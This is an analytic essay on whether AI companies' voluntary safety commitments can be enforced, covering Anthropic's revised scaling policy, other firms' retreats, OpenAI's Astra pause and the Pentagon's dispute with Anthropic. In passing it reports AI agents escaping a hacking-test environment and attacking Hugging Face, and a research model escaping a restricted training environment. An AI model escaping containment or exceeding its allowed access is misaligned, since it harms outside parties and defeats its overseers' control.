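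Two of the three reasons depend on competition, and only the ambiguity of the thresholds would have troubled a company with no competitors. Under the old policy, if a safeguard couldn't yet be built, Anthropic would wait until it could. That was a reason to abandon the promise only if waiting was unacceptable, and it was unacceptable to Anthropic because its rivals would not wait. The political climate matters for much the same reason, since regulation would have held the rivals back too.

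Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance would be easy, but decided that keeping the promise only in name would defeat the purpose. Williams and Freund report that the old arrangement also discouraged candour. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it.

In its new policy, Anthropic describes how pausing alone could leave the world less safe, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". That weakens the argument from competition, at least as an account of what had already happened, because no rival had forced the company to choose between its promise and its competitive position. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice and thought it knew how it would choose.

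### Whether Anthropic broke its word

On the definition used here, Anthropic did not commit a breach in February 2026, because it changed the promise before doing anything the promise forbade. Many people who had followed the policy closely disagreed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not give in to temptation later. Some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

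Critics now quoted Hubinger's earlier defence of the policy back at him. He replied that he had claimed only that Anthropic had drawn its lines clearly, not that it would never move them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had always described the policy in weaker terms, as even Habryka accepted.

The dispute is about which promise Anthropic made. It kept its word if it promised only to pause under stated conditions until it announced otherwise, but the revision broke its promise if it had also promised not to release itself from those conditions. The written policy supports the narrower reading, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend it. For the wider reading, critics rely mostly on what individual employees said in conversation and online. Those remarks are unlikely to bind the company in court, but Anthropic benefited from the impression they left. Williams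 and Freund, who largely accept its reasons for the change, say it failed to correct that impression.

For some critics this was the second such disappointment. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did so, they pointed him to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust the company.

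Defenders of the revision mostly argue that it was better than the alternatives. Williams and Freund describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when that was false. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the last option, though they at first reacted badly to the news. thezvi, a much harsher critic, agrees that announcing the change early is more honest than quietly breaking the promise later or amending the policy just before a release, but he still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. Habryka similarly argues that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer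 for having published it.

When a company openly revises a promise instead of silently breaking it, outsiders can stop relying on the promise before it fails them. That doesn't help anyone who has already chosen an employer or supported a policy because of it. Open revision also removes a sanction. Williams and Freund note that releasing a model in defiance of a pledge to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

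The revision did not obviously hurt Anthropic commercially either. The Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, five months after the revision. Customers clearly did not leave in large numbers, though recruits or safety researchers may still have lost trust in the company.

### Retreats by other companies

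OpenAI had given itself a way to relax its own commitments almost a year earlier. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

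OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, though they sound demanding. Its clause is somewhat narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024, because it applies only after a rival has released the system, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. In both cases, the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges how dangerous its competitor is.

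After employee protests in 2018, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it replaced the list with more general commitments to human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, in which they thought democracies should lead.

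Other developers had already relaxed their bans on military use. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and in November of that year Meta allowed American defence agencies to use its Llama models, whose terms had barred military use. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military applications and were seeking defence partnerships.

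Refusing military work gives revenue to rivals, rather than slowing a company down as restraint does in a race to release a model. It may not even prevent the work, because another supplier can take the contract. But executives may also have changed their minds about whether the work is wrong. Hassabis and Manyika made a moral argument for democratic leadership as well as a competitive one, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each argument mattered.

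### Two attempts to measure the pattern

Individual cases could mislead, since retreats from promises get more news coverage than quiet compliance. The Future of Life Institute published a broader index in July 2026. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and organised it under 37 indicators, such as the quality of a company's safety framework and its protection of whistleblowers. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale that goes up to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The French developer Mistral came last with 0.33.

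The index found that the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The evidence about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta is weaker than the overall finding suggests, because the institute's discussion of safety frameworks attributes the claims about them to a single reviewer. That reviewer judged that OpenAI had made its requirements adjustable in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also gone back on its commitments.

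The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it is not a neutral observer. It organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and was behind the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. The institute chose all the indicators and assembled the evidence, but left the grading to the panel. Its conclusion that companies should restore their pause commitments is unsurprising. However, anyone can confirm the retreats without relying on the institute's opinion by comparing the old and new versions of the documents, as Zhu did.

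The four companies that had gone back on their pledges scored higher in the ranking than all the others. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published safety framework, so they had no pause commitment in one to weaken. Judging companies only by their retreats would make those without a framework look the most reliable.

Wang and colleagues studied whether companies had kept their 2023 White House commitments as originally worded. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for the promise to secure model weights was only 17%. These scores cover only what companies had disclosed, so actual compliance could be higher.

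Every signatory made the same promises to the same government, with no penalty for breaking them, yet some could show far more evidence of keeping them than others. Part of the difference reflects their businesses, because the signatories included chip and software companies such as Nvidia and Adobe as well as frontier developers. But the company leading the race had the best record, which we would not expect if competition alone decided whether companies kept unenforced promises.

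### Promises kept at a cost

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. The company was not certain that the model had reached the threshold for them, but could no longer show that it hadn't. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The company also tightened security around its model weights. It says that it developed better classifiers than it otherwise would have because the policy required them, and that the overall costs of the safeguards were "reasonable".

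Anthropic kept this promise, but had made it easier to keep earlier the same month. Version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had access to systems handling the weights. This was a much smaller change than dropping the pause.

OpenAI made a choice that required a greater sacrifice in the summer of 2026. In July, during a test of hacking skills, its AI agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability in Astra, a new model it was testing. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out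 new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

The order of events matters, because the pause is easy to misdescribe as the consequence of a formal rating:

- After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and let them resume only under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
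- On 7 August it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause and added that its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It began releasing the model within days, as Fortune (2026) reported.

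OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating only after the large run had restarted. The hold followed the July attack and the early evidence about Astra, and only some of OpenAI's actions fulfilled a promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused training more widely in response to an accident, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

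OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. OpenAI was also in a poor commercial position. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and 刘 reports that investors were disappointed to see it lagging behind Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI did not invoke its clause about rivals in any of the posts about these measures. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety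 standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

There are less flattering explanations. 刘 describes online commenters who suspected a marketing exercise, or wondered whether safety might become a convenient excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could not tell, because OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. The company also had selfish reasons to stop. Agents that can break out of a test environment endanger the company running them, and another attack on an outside firm would have been very damaging. In the earlier game, this means the July attack had lowered the payoff from skipping precautions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports a further pause in September, after an internal research model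 escaped from a restricted training environment.

In early 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to drop its limits on how the military could use its models.

### How much competition explains

Companies blame competition for most of these retreats, but their word is weak evidence that competition was the cause. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise would rather point to its rivals than admit that it changed its mind or hadn't thought the promise through.

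Bad drafting clearly contributed. Anthropic promised to meet undefined requirements at ASL-4 and above, and tied them to thresholds that it later found it could not measure. Karnofsky defends the new policy partly by arguing that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding commitments well. Bad drafting also seems the most likely explanation for changes with no obvious competitive benefit, such as the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic had come to think these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

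Beliefs about what governments and rivals would do also changed. Anthropic had expected governments to act once the dangers became visible, and they mostly didn't. The AI researcher known as davidad, whom thezvi quotes, thought that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement. By 2026 he no longer considered such an agreement plausible and judged that racing was the right move, for safety as well as profit. But giving up on slowing down because nobody else will slow down is still a response to competition.

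Anthropic gave up its promise even though, as thezvi points out, it was arguably in the lead by the time of the revision. A lead does little to relieve the pressure to compete when a rival is close behind, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

The best evidence that competition influenced companies is that the promises they kept were less burdensome than the ones they gave up. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which were manageable, and made them unconditional. It gave up the promise to pause, which might have stopped its development for years while it waited for security that nobody yet knew how to build. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, held one large run for longer and took on a permanent expense for monitoring, but it still released Astra within about a month of first suspecting that the model was dangerous. 刘 reports that Altman said the pause would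 affect only later releases.

These cases are few, and the companies chose what to disclose about them. No frontier developer is known to have kept a safety promise when doing so meant losing its place among the leaders. The claim that competition rewards companies for breaking their promises therefore seems too strong for precautions that take weeks, but about right for those that could take years. A penalty large enough to outweigh a few weeks' delay would mostly protect promises that the leading companies have shown some willingness to keep anyway. Enforcing the promise to pause would have required a penalty large enough to outweigh losing a place among the leaders.

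## Whether people who disagree about values can share binding rules

Competition tempts a company to break a promise it believes in, whereas people who disagree about what fairness or safety requires may never agree on a common rule, or may refuse to obey one they think is wrong. The second premise of the sceptical argument is that they will refuse. How plausible this is depends on what they disagree about.

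### What people disagree about

Suppose a city's police want to use AI to recognise faces at railway stations, and some residents object. They could disagree about any of four things:

- Ends. Some residents think that moving about unrecognised is valuable in itself, and the police chief doesn't.
- The weight of shared ends. Everyone wants both privacy and fewer assaults, but some people would give up more of one for the other.
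- Facts and risks. The two sides expect different numbers of mistaken arrests.
- Who should decide. The chief considers it an operational matter, the residents want the city council to vote, and the company selling the system has a policy of its own.

A trial at one station could settle much of the dispute about facts. People who weigh privacy and safety differently can compromise, for example by searching only for suspects in violent crimes. People with different goals find compromise harder, although they may still want the same rule. Disagreement about who should decide damages enforcement most, because every rule needs someone to interpret it and punish breaches. Residents who lose a vote may still obey the result because they accept the council's authority, but this gives no reason to obey to residents who reject that authority.

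People also disguise one kind of disagreement as another. A resident who opposes surveillance on principle may argue about error rates, because errors worry more people, and will still object once the errors are fixed.

### Eighty-four sets of guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents containing guidelines for AI from companies, governments, universities and other bodies, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

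| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What the documents disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Whether to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or something else |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether it means avoiding bias, letting people appeal against decisions, or sharing the benefits of AI |
| Doing no harm | 60 | Whether AI must never cause foreseeable harm, or developers should weigh and reduce harms they can't avoid |
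| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry should answer for AI, and whether an AI system ever could |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it through technical design, more research or regulation |

The counts overstate how much the documents agree. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under transparency whether it called for explaining an AI system's decisions, disclosing information or simply communicating. Two documents could therefore count as agreeing while asking for different or even conflicting things. Removing bias from a system may require larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to combine with giving people more control over their own data.

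Some of the differences look more like conflicts of interest than conflicts of values. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations made most of the proposals for audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias.

The survey is a poor guide to what the world's people value. Organisations in the United States and Britain wrote 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one of its own. An organisation can also endorse fairness without giving anything up. Even so, these guidelines show little open disagreement about ends. The main questions they leave unsettled are which principle takes priority when two conflict and who should enforce the principles.

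### What medicine has that AI development lacks

The principles common to these guidelines closely resemble those of medical ethics, which ask doctors to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and treat people justly. Doctors argue about ethics too, yet medical boards can stop a negligent doctor from practising. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that AI developers can't expect their principles to succeed as medicine's have, because developers lack four things that doctors have.

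Doctors share a common aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient, and a company's main duty is to its shareholders. That is a good reason not to rely on developers' consciences, but rules can bind people who have no common aim. A landlord and a tenant want different things, and a court will hold both to the lease. Mittelstadt himself credits strict regulation with preventing hospitals and other medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit. Some AI companies have tried to change whom they serve. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, but in general only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

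Doctors also have a long professional tradition. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it many times since. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. But a tradition may achieve little without enforcement. The Nuremberg Code set out rules for experiments on people in 1947, after atrocities by Nazi doctors, yet American health officials continued to leave Black men with syphilis untreated in the Tuskegee study until 1972. Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974.

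Mittelstadt next argues that medicine has tested methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees that build up precedents. People who agree on a principle can still disagree about the rules that follow from it, because concepts like fairness and dignity are "essentially contested", which means that people can dispute their meaning rationally and in good faith. This was probably the best of the four points in 2019, and it is still a good one for fairness, since developers have to choose between conflicting definitions. It is somewhat weaker now for dangers such as biological weapons, which developers' safety frameworks tie to particular safeguards.

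AI development also lacks accountability. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, but the main professional bodies in computing can only expel a member, who can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code of ethics made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. He thought stronger accountability for AI developers unlikely in the near term. Since then the European Union and several American states have imposed legal duties on frontier developers, without their legislators first having to agree on what fairness means.

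Mittelstadt argues convincingly that principles *alone* are not enough, but he gives the second premise little support. One of his proposals is to license the developers of high-risk AI, which would be pointless if a licence could bind only people with the same values. Medicine's rules don't depend on shared values either, since doctors who disagree about abortion or assisted dying work under the same malpractice law.

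### From disagreement to illegitimacy

A more ambitious version of the second premise concerns legitimacy, the right to impose a rule on others:

1. Nobody may force a rule on people unless their own values give them reason to accept it.
2. The people whom AI affects do not share the same values.
3. So no rule about AI gives all of them reason to accept it.
4. So nobody may enforce such a rule on all of them.
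5. People will not obey rules that nobody has the right to impose, so enforcement will also fail in practice.

The first step appeals to anyone who thinks a government owes its citizens a justification. Taken literally, though, it would let a single fanatic make a law against murder illegitimate by objecting to it, so most philosophers who accept something like it count only reasonable objections. The second step is true of many values but not all, since people who disagree about privacy nearly all agree that nobody should help a stranger start an epidemic.

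The main mistake is in the move from the second step to the third. People can each have their own reasons to accept a rule without sharing the values behind it. The fifth step is also doubtful, because governments routinely collect taxes from people who think those taxes are unjust.

The argument from disagreement about values is weakest against a voluntary commitment. A company that chose its own promise can hardly complain that holding it to that promise imposes someone else's values on it. It could still object if others read more into the promise than it meant.

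### The same rule for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the idea, most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993), that people can support common rules for different reasons, without having to convert one another. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Christian may support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, a utilitarian because persecution causes misery, and a follower of Kant because people should govern their own lives.

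Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. When Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other in sixteenth-century Europe, it was often only because neither could impose its faith on the other. An overlapping consensus is more stable because each side has moral reasons for the rule, which remain when the balance of power shifts. Two companies that keep their promises only because each could retaliate have a modus vivendi, and it fails if one of them gets far enough ahead.

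Rawls's theory is about citizens of a constitutional democracy who are willing to offer each other fair terms. Rival companies and hostile states may not be willing to, so we can't assume the theory covers them.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on who should win a case while disagreeing about the theory that justifies the result. Similarly, people can agree to protect an endangered species even if some value it for its own sake, others think it might yield a medicine, and others believe God made it. Sunstein advised people who can't agree on a general principle to try to agree on something more specific. He also described the reverse, in which people endorse an abstraction such as equality but disagree about what it requires.

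A rule is easier to enforce when people agree on the conduct it requires, even if they differ over the reasons, because an auditor or a court has to judge conduct. Most AI guidelines lack that agreement, since their publishers all endorse the word "fairness" but differ over what developers should do. A priest, a general and an insurer could, for example, all support the following rule without knowing one another's reasons: no developer may release a model that helps novices make pathogens until an outside laboratory has tried and failed to defeat its safeguards.

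In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked which values AI systems should follow when people disagree. He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different outlooks can endorse, rather than to identify the one true moral theory. He considered three ways of finding them. One is to look for an existing overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, which several religious and philosophical traditions support for their own reasons. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own position in society and so cannot favour it. The third is to combine people's actual views, for instance by voting.

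Gabriel was writing about the values of AI systems, but his last two methods are also useful for developers' promises because they are procedures. People who can't find common values might still agree on a fair way to choose a rule.

Critics can reply that people who agree on a rule without settling their reasons have no shared reasons to apply when a new case comes up. One person might support a ban on "mass surveillance" to protect privacy, another to prevent tyranny and a third to prevent false accusations. Suppose someone then proposes a highly accurate AI system that profiles every citizen from data already on sale, under close supervision by a court. The third person no longer objects, the second hesitates and the first is appalled. They had agreed only on cases where all their reasons supported the ban. Sunstein accepted that people sometimes have to argue about theory.

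### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons kill without a person directing them. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how these limits led to a lawsuit.

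In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

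The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin first granted Anthropic temporary protection (*anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*), then ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had no real evidence that the company would sabotage its own product. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against him because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Lin added that the Department was free to choose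 another supplier.

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it heard Anthropic's case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling on the separate designation also remains in effect (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

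The two cases came out differently partly because they involved different laws. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The one in the Washington case is broader, and the majority there read it as covering "any person" who may manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law for contractors who openly enforce limits that the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually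 unchecked power" over contractors. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request.

The two sides disagreed less about ends than their public insults suggest. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. At the February meeting Hegseth called these concerns "understandable". Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Their dispute was over who should set the limits on the Department's use of Claude. Hegseth insisted that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the Department. Anthropic thought that a supplier could decide which uses it was willing to sell its product for.

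The government's view has some merit. Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Department, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to telephone them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. That would be a strange arrangement in wartime. But "all lawful uses" is a satisfactory answer only if the law already deals with the use in question, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law did not.

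This dispute gives some support to the objection that thin agreements fail in hard cases, but the Department had used Claude under both limits for more than a year. It had also granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. It did not identify the limits as a security risk until it wanted them removed. The Department, at least, seems to have treated the arrangement as a modus vivendi, accepting the limits until it decided that it no longer had to.

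Very different groups also backed Anthropic in court. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists supporting briefs from Catholic moral theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, a taxpayers' group, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. They agreed on one case without sharing a theory, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. Their agreement may not extend beyond that case, since someone can think the Department broke the law and still want it to have autonomous weapons.

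### When a government punishes a kept promise

The government penalized Anthropic for keeping a promise. According to the Clearinghouse, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It could have avoided that risk by dropping two restrictions. A larger legal penalty for breaking the promise would not obviously have helped, because the government that would normally impose it was demanding that Anthropic drop the restrictions.

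The two courts even disagreed about what the government had punished. According to Lin, it was mainly Anthropic's criticism. The D.C. Circuit held that the Department excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The D.C. Circuit's account is more worrying for the enforceability of commitments, because it means the government penalised Anthropic for keeping its limits and did so legally.

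Anthropic had no way of policing those limits. It couldn't see how the Department used Claude, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Department had it. The Department could probably have ignored the restrictions without Anthropic finding out, yet it fought to remove them. This suggests that it either took its contracts seriously or objected on principle to a supplier setting conditions. Hegseth's remarks about veto power support the second explanation.

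The effect may be larger on other companies than on Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Any developer considering a promise to limit military use now has to take that risk into account. Even so, the government did not make the promise impossible to keep. Anthropic kept both limits, the California court struck down the ban on contractors' dealings with it, and by April officials were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos.

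### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. People who worry about misuse see an obvious danger in this, because a user can strip the safety filters from a private copy and the developer can't recall it. Mistral, which publishes its models this way, sees openness as a safeguard. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports Mistral's complaint that the Future of Life Institute's index, which ranked it last, penalises open models. Mistral argued that businesses can give an open model the safety controls that suit their circumstances. It also sees a risk in letting "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe for everybody else, and considers open models, which outsiders can examine, the check on that power.

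Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument, just as companies that keep their weights secret have one in the opposite argument. Part of the dispute is about facts, namely how much a model adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere and whether outside researchers will discover its flaws before criminals exploit them. Experiments could narrow these differences, but they would not show how to weigh the harm that many people could do with a powerful tool against the harm that a few could do by controlling it. They also would not settle whether the developer or the user should choose the safeguards.

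Compromise is harder here than it was over Claude, because a contract can exclude two uses and permit the rest, whereas publishing the weights permits every use. Each side also regards the other's safeguard as a danger. The sides might still agree that developers should promise to publish a model's weights only if an outside laboratory had tried to remove the safeguards and found that the model still gave novices no real help with biological weapons. Mistral could accept this because most models would stay open and outsiders would examine them, and its critics could accept it because the most dangerous ability would stay out of circulation.

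That agreement would last until a leading model failed the test. Mistral would then have to either break its promise or keep its best model closed, which would add to the concentration of power it warns about. Caution has one advantage here, because a developer can publish a secret model later but can't withdraw a published one. Scrutiny may reveal that an open model is dangerous only when it is too late to do much about it. This won't persuade someone who thinks a monopoly on powerful AI would be just as hard to undo.

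### Principles and institutions

Pope Leo XIV rejects the second premise. In October 2026 he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

Judging by the published guidelines, he is mostly right about ends. But people can know a principle without knowing what follows from it. In the same speech, the Pope said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Hegseth could accept that and still reject Anthropic's limits by insisting that his own commanders provide the oversight.

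The Pentagon dispute is better evidence for the Pope's point about institutions. By then the two sides disagreed about almost everything else, but both argued their case before judges whose authority neither denied. But the judges could rule only on whether the government had acted lawfully. Nobody had the job of deciding whether Claude was fit to control weapons, or how much surveillance is acceptable once AI makes it cheap. A body with that job could have bound both sides without changing either side's mind, as a medical board binds doctors who disagree.

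A judge able to enforce such rules would need authority over governments as well as companies, and governments would have to grant it. The second premise therefore overstates the problem of differing values and is too vague about the problem of power. People with different values can often accept the same rule, especially a narrow one about a danger they all fear. It is much harder to get a party to accept a judge when it expects to win without one.

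## Writing rules precisely enough to tell when they are broken

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that nobody can state the rules for AI precisely, because they have to cover systems that don't exist yet. Legislators have often had to regulate things they couldn't describe in advance. They can write a rule, which fixes beforehand what counts as a breach, or a standard such as "reasonable care", which leaves a judge to decide that later.

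### When to decide in advance

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to create because legislators have to work out its content themselves. With a standard, every driver has to guess what it requires and every court has to work that out afresh.

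The choice between an exact rule and a general standard therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a regulator would spend $5 million on research and hearings to write an exact rule about model safeguards, and each case under the rule would cost $20,000 to decide. A standard of "adequate safeguards" would cost only $500,000 to write, but each case would cost $200,000, because both sides would hire experts to argue about what is adequate. The rule saves $180,000 per case, so it recovers its extra $4.5 million after 25 cases. A speed limit reaches 25 cases within days, but a rule about frontier models might never reach that number, because few developers release such models and the technology may outdate the rule first.

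Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what that is before they act. This favours rules, especially where mistakes are irreversible. If a judge finds a developer's safeguards inadequate only after an epidemic, the ruling comes too late to prevent it. A standard for catastrophic risks is much more useful if someone applies it before a model is released, as aviation authorities do with new aircraft.

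Exact rules catch some harmless conduct and miss some dangerous conduct. A speed limit penalises a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty motorway and permits a reckless one to drive at the limit in fog. A standard of reasonable care can treat both drivers sensibly, but it is easier for a company to exploit. The company knows what its precautions cost and the judge doesn't, so it can exaggerate the expense of a good safeguard and present a poor one as reasonable.

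### The gaps in every contract

Private parties face the same problem when they draft a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) observes that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, meaning that they don't specify what to do in every situation. Drafters can't foresee everything, and it would cost too much to provide for every remote possibility they do foresee. They also leave out things that no court could check, such as whether an employee is really trying.

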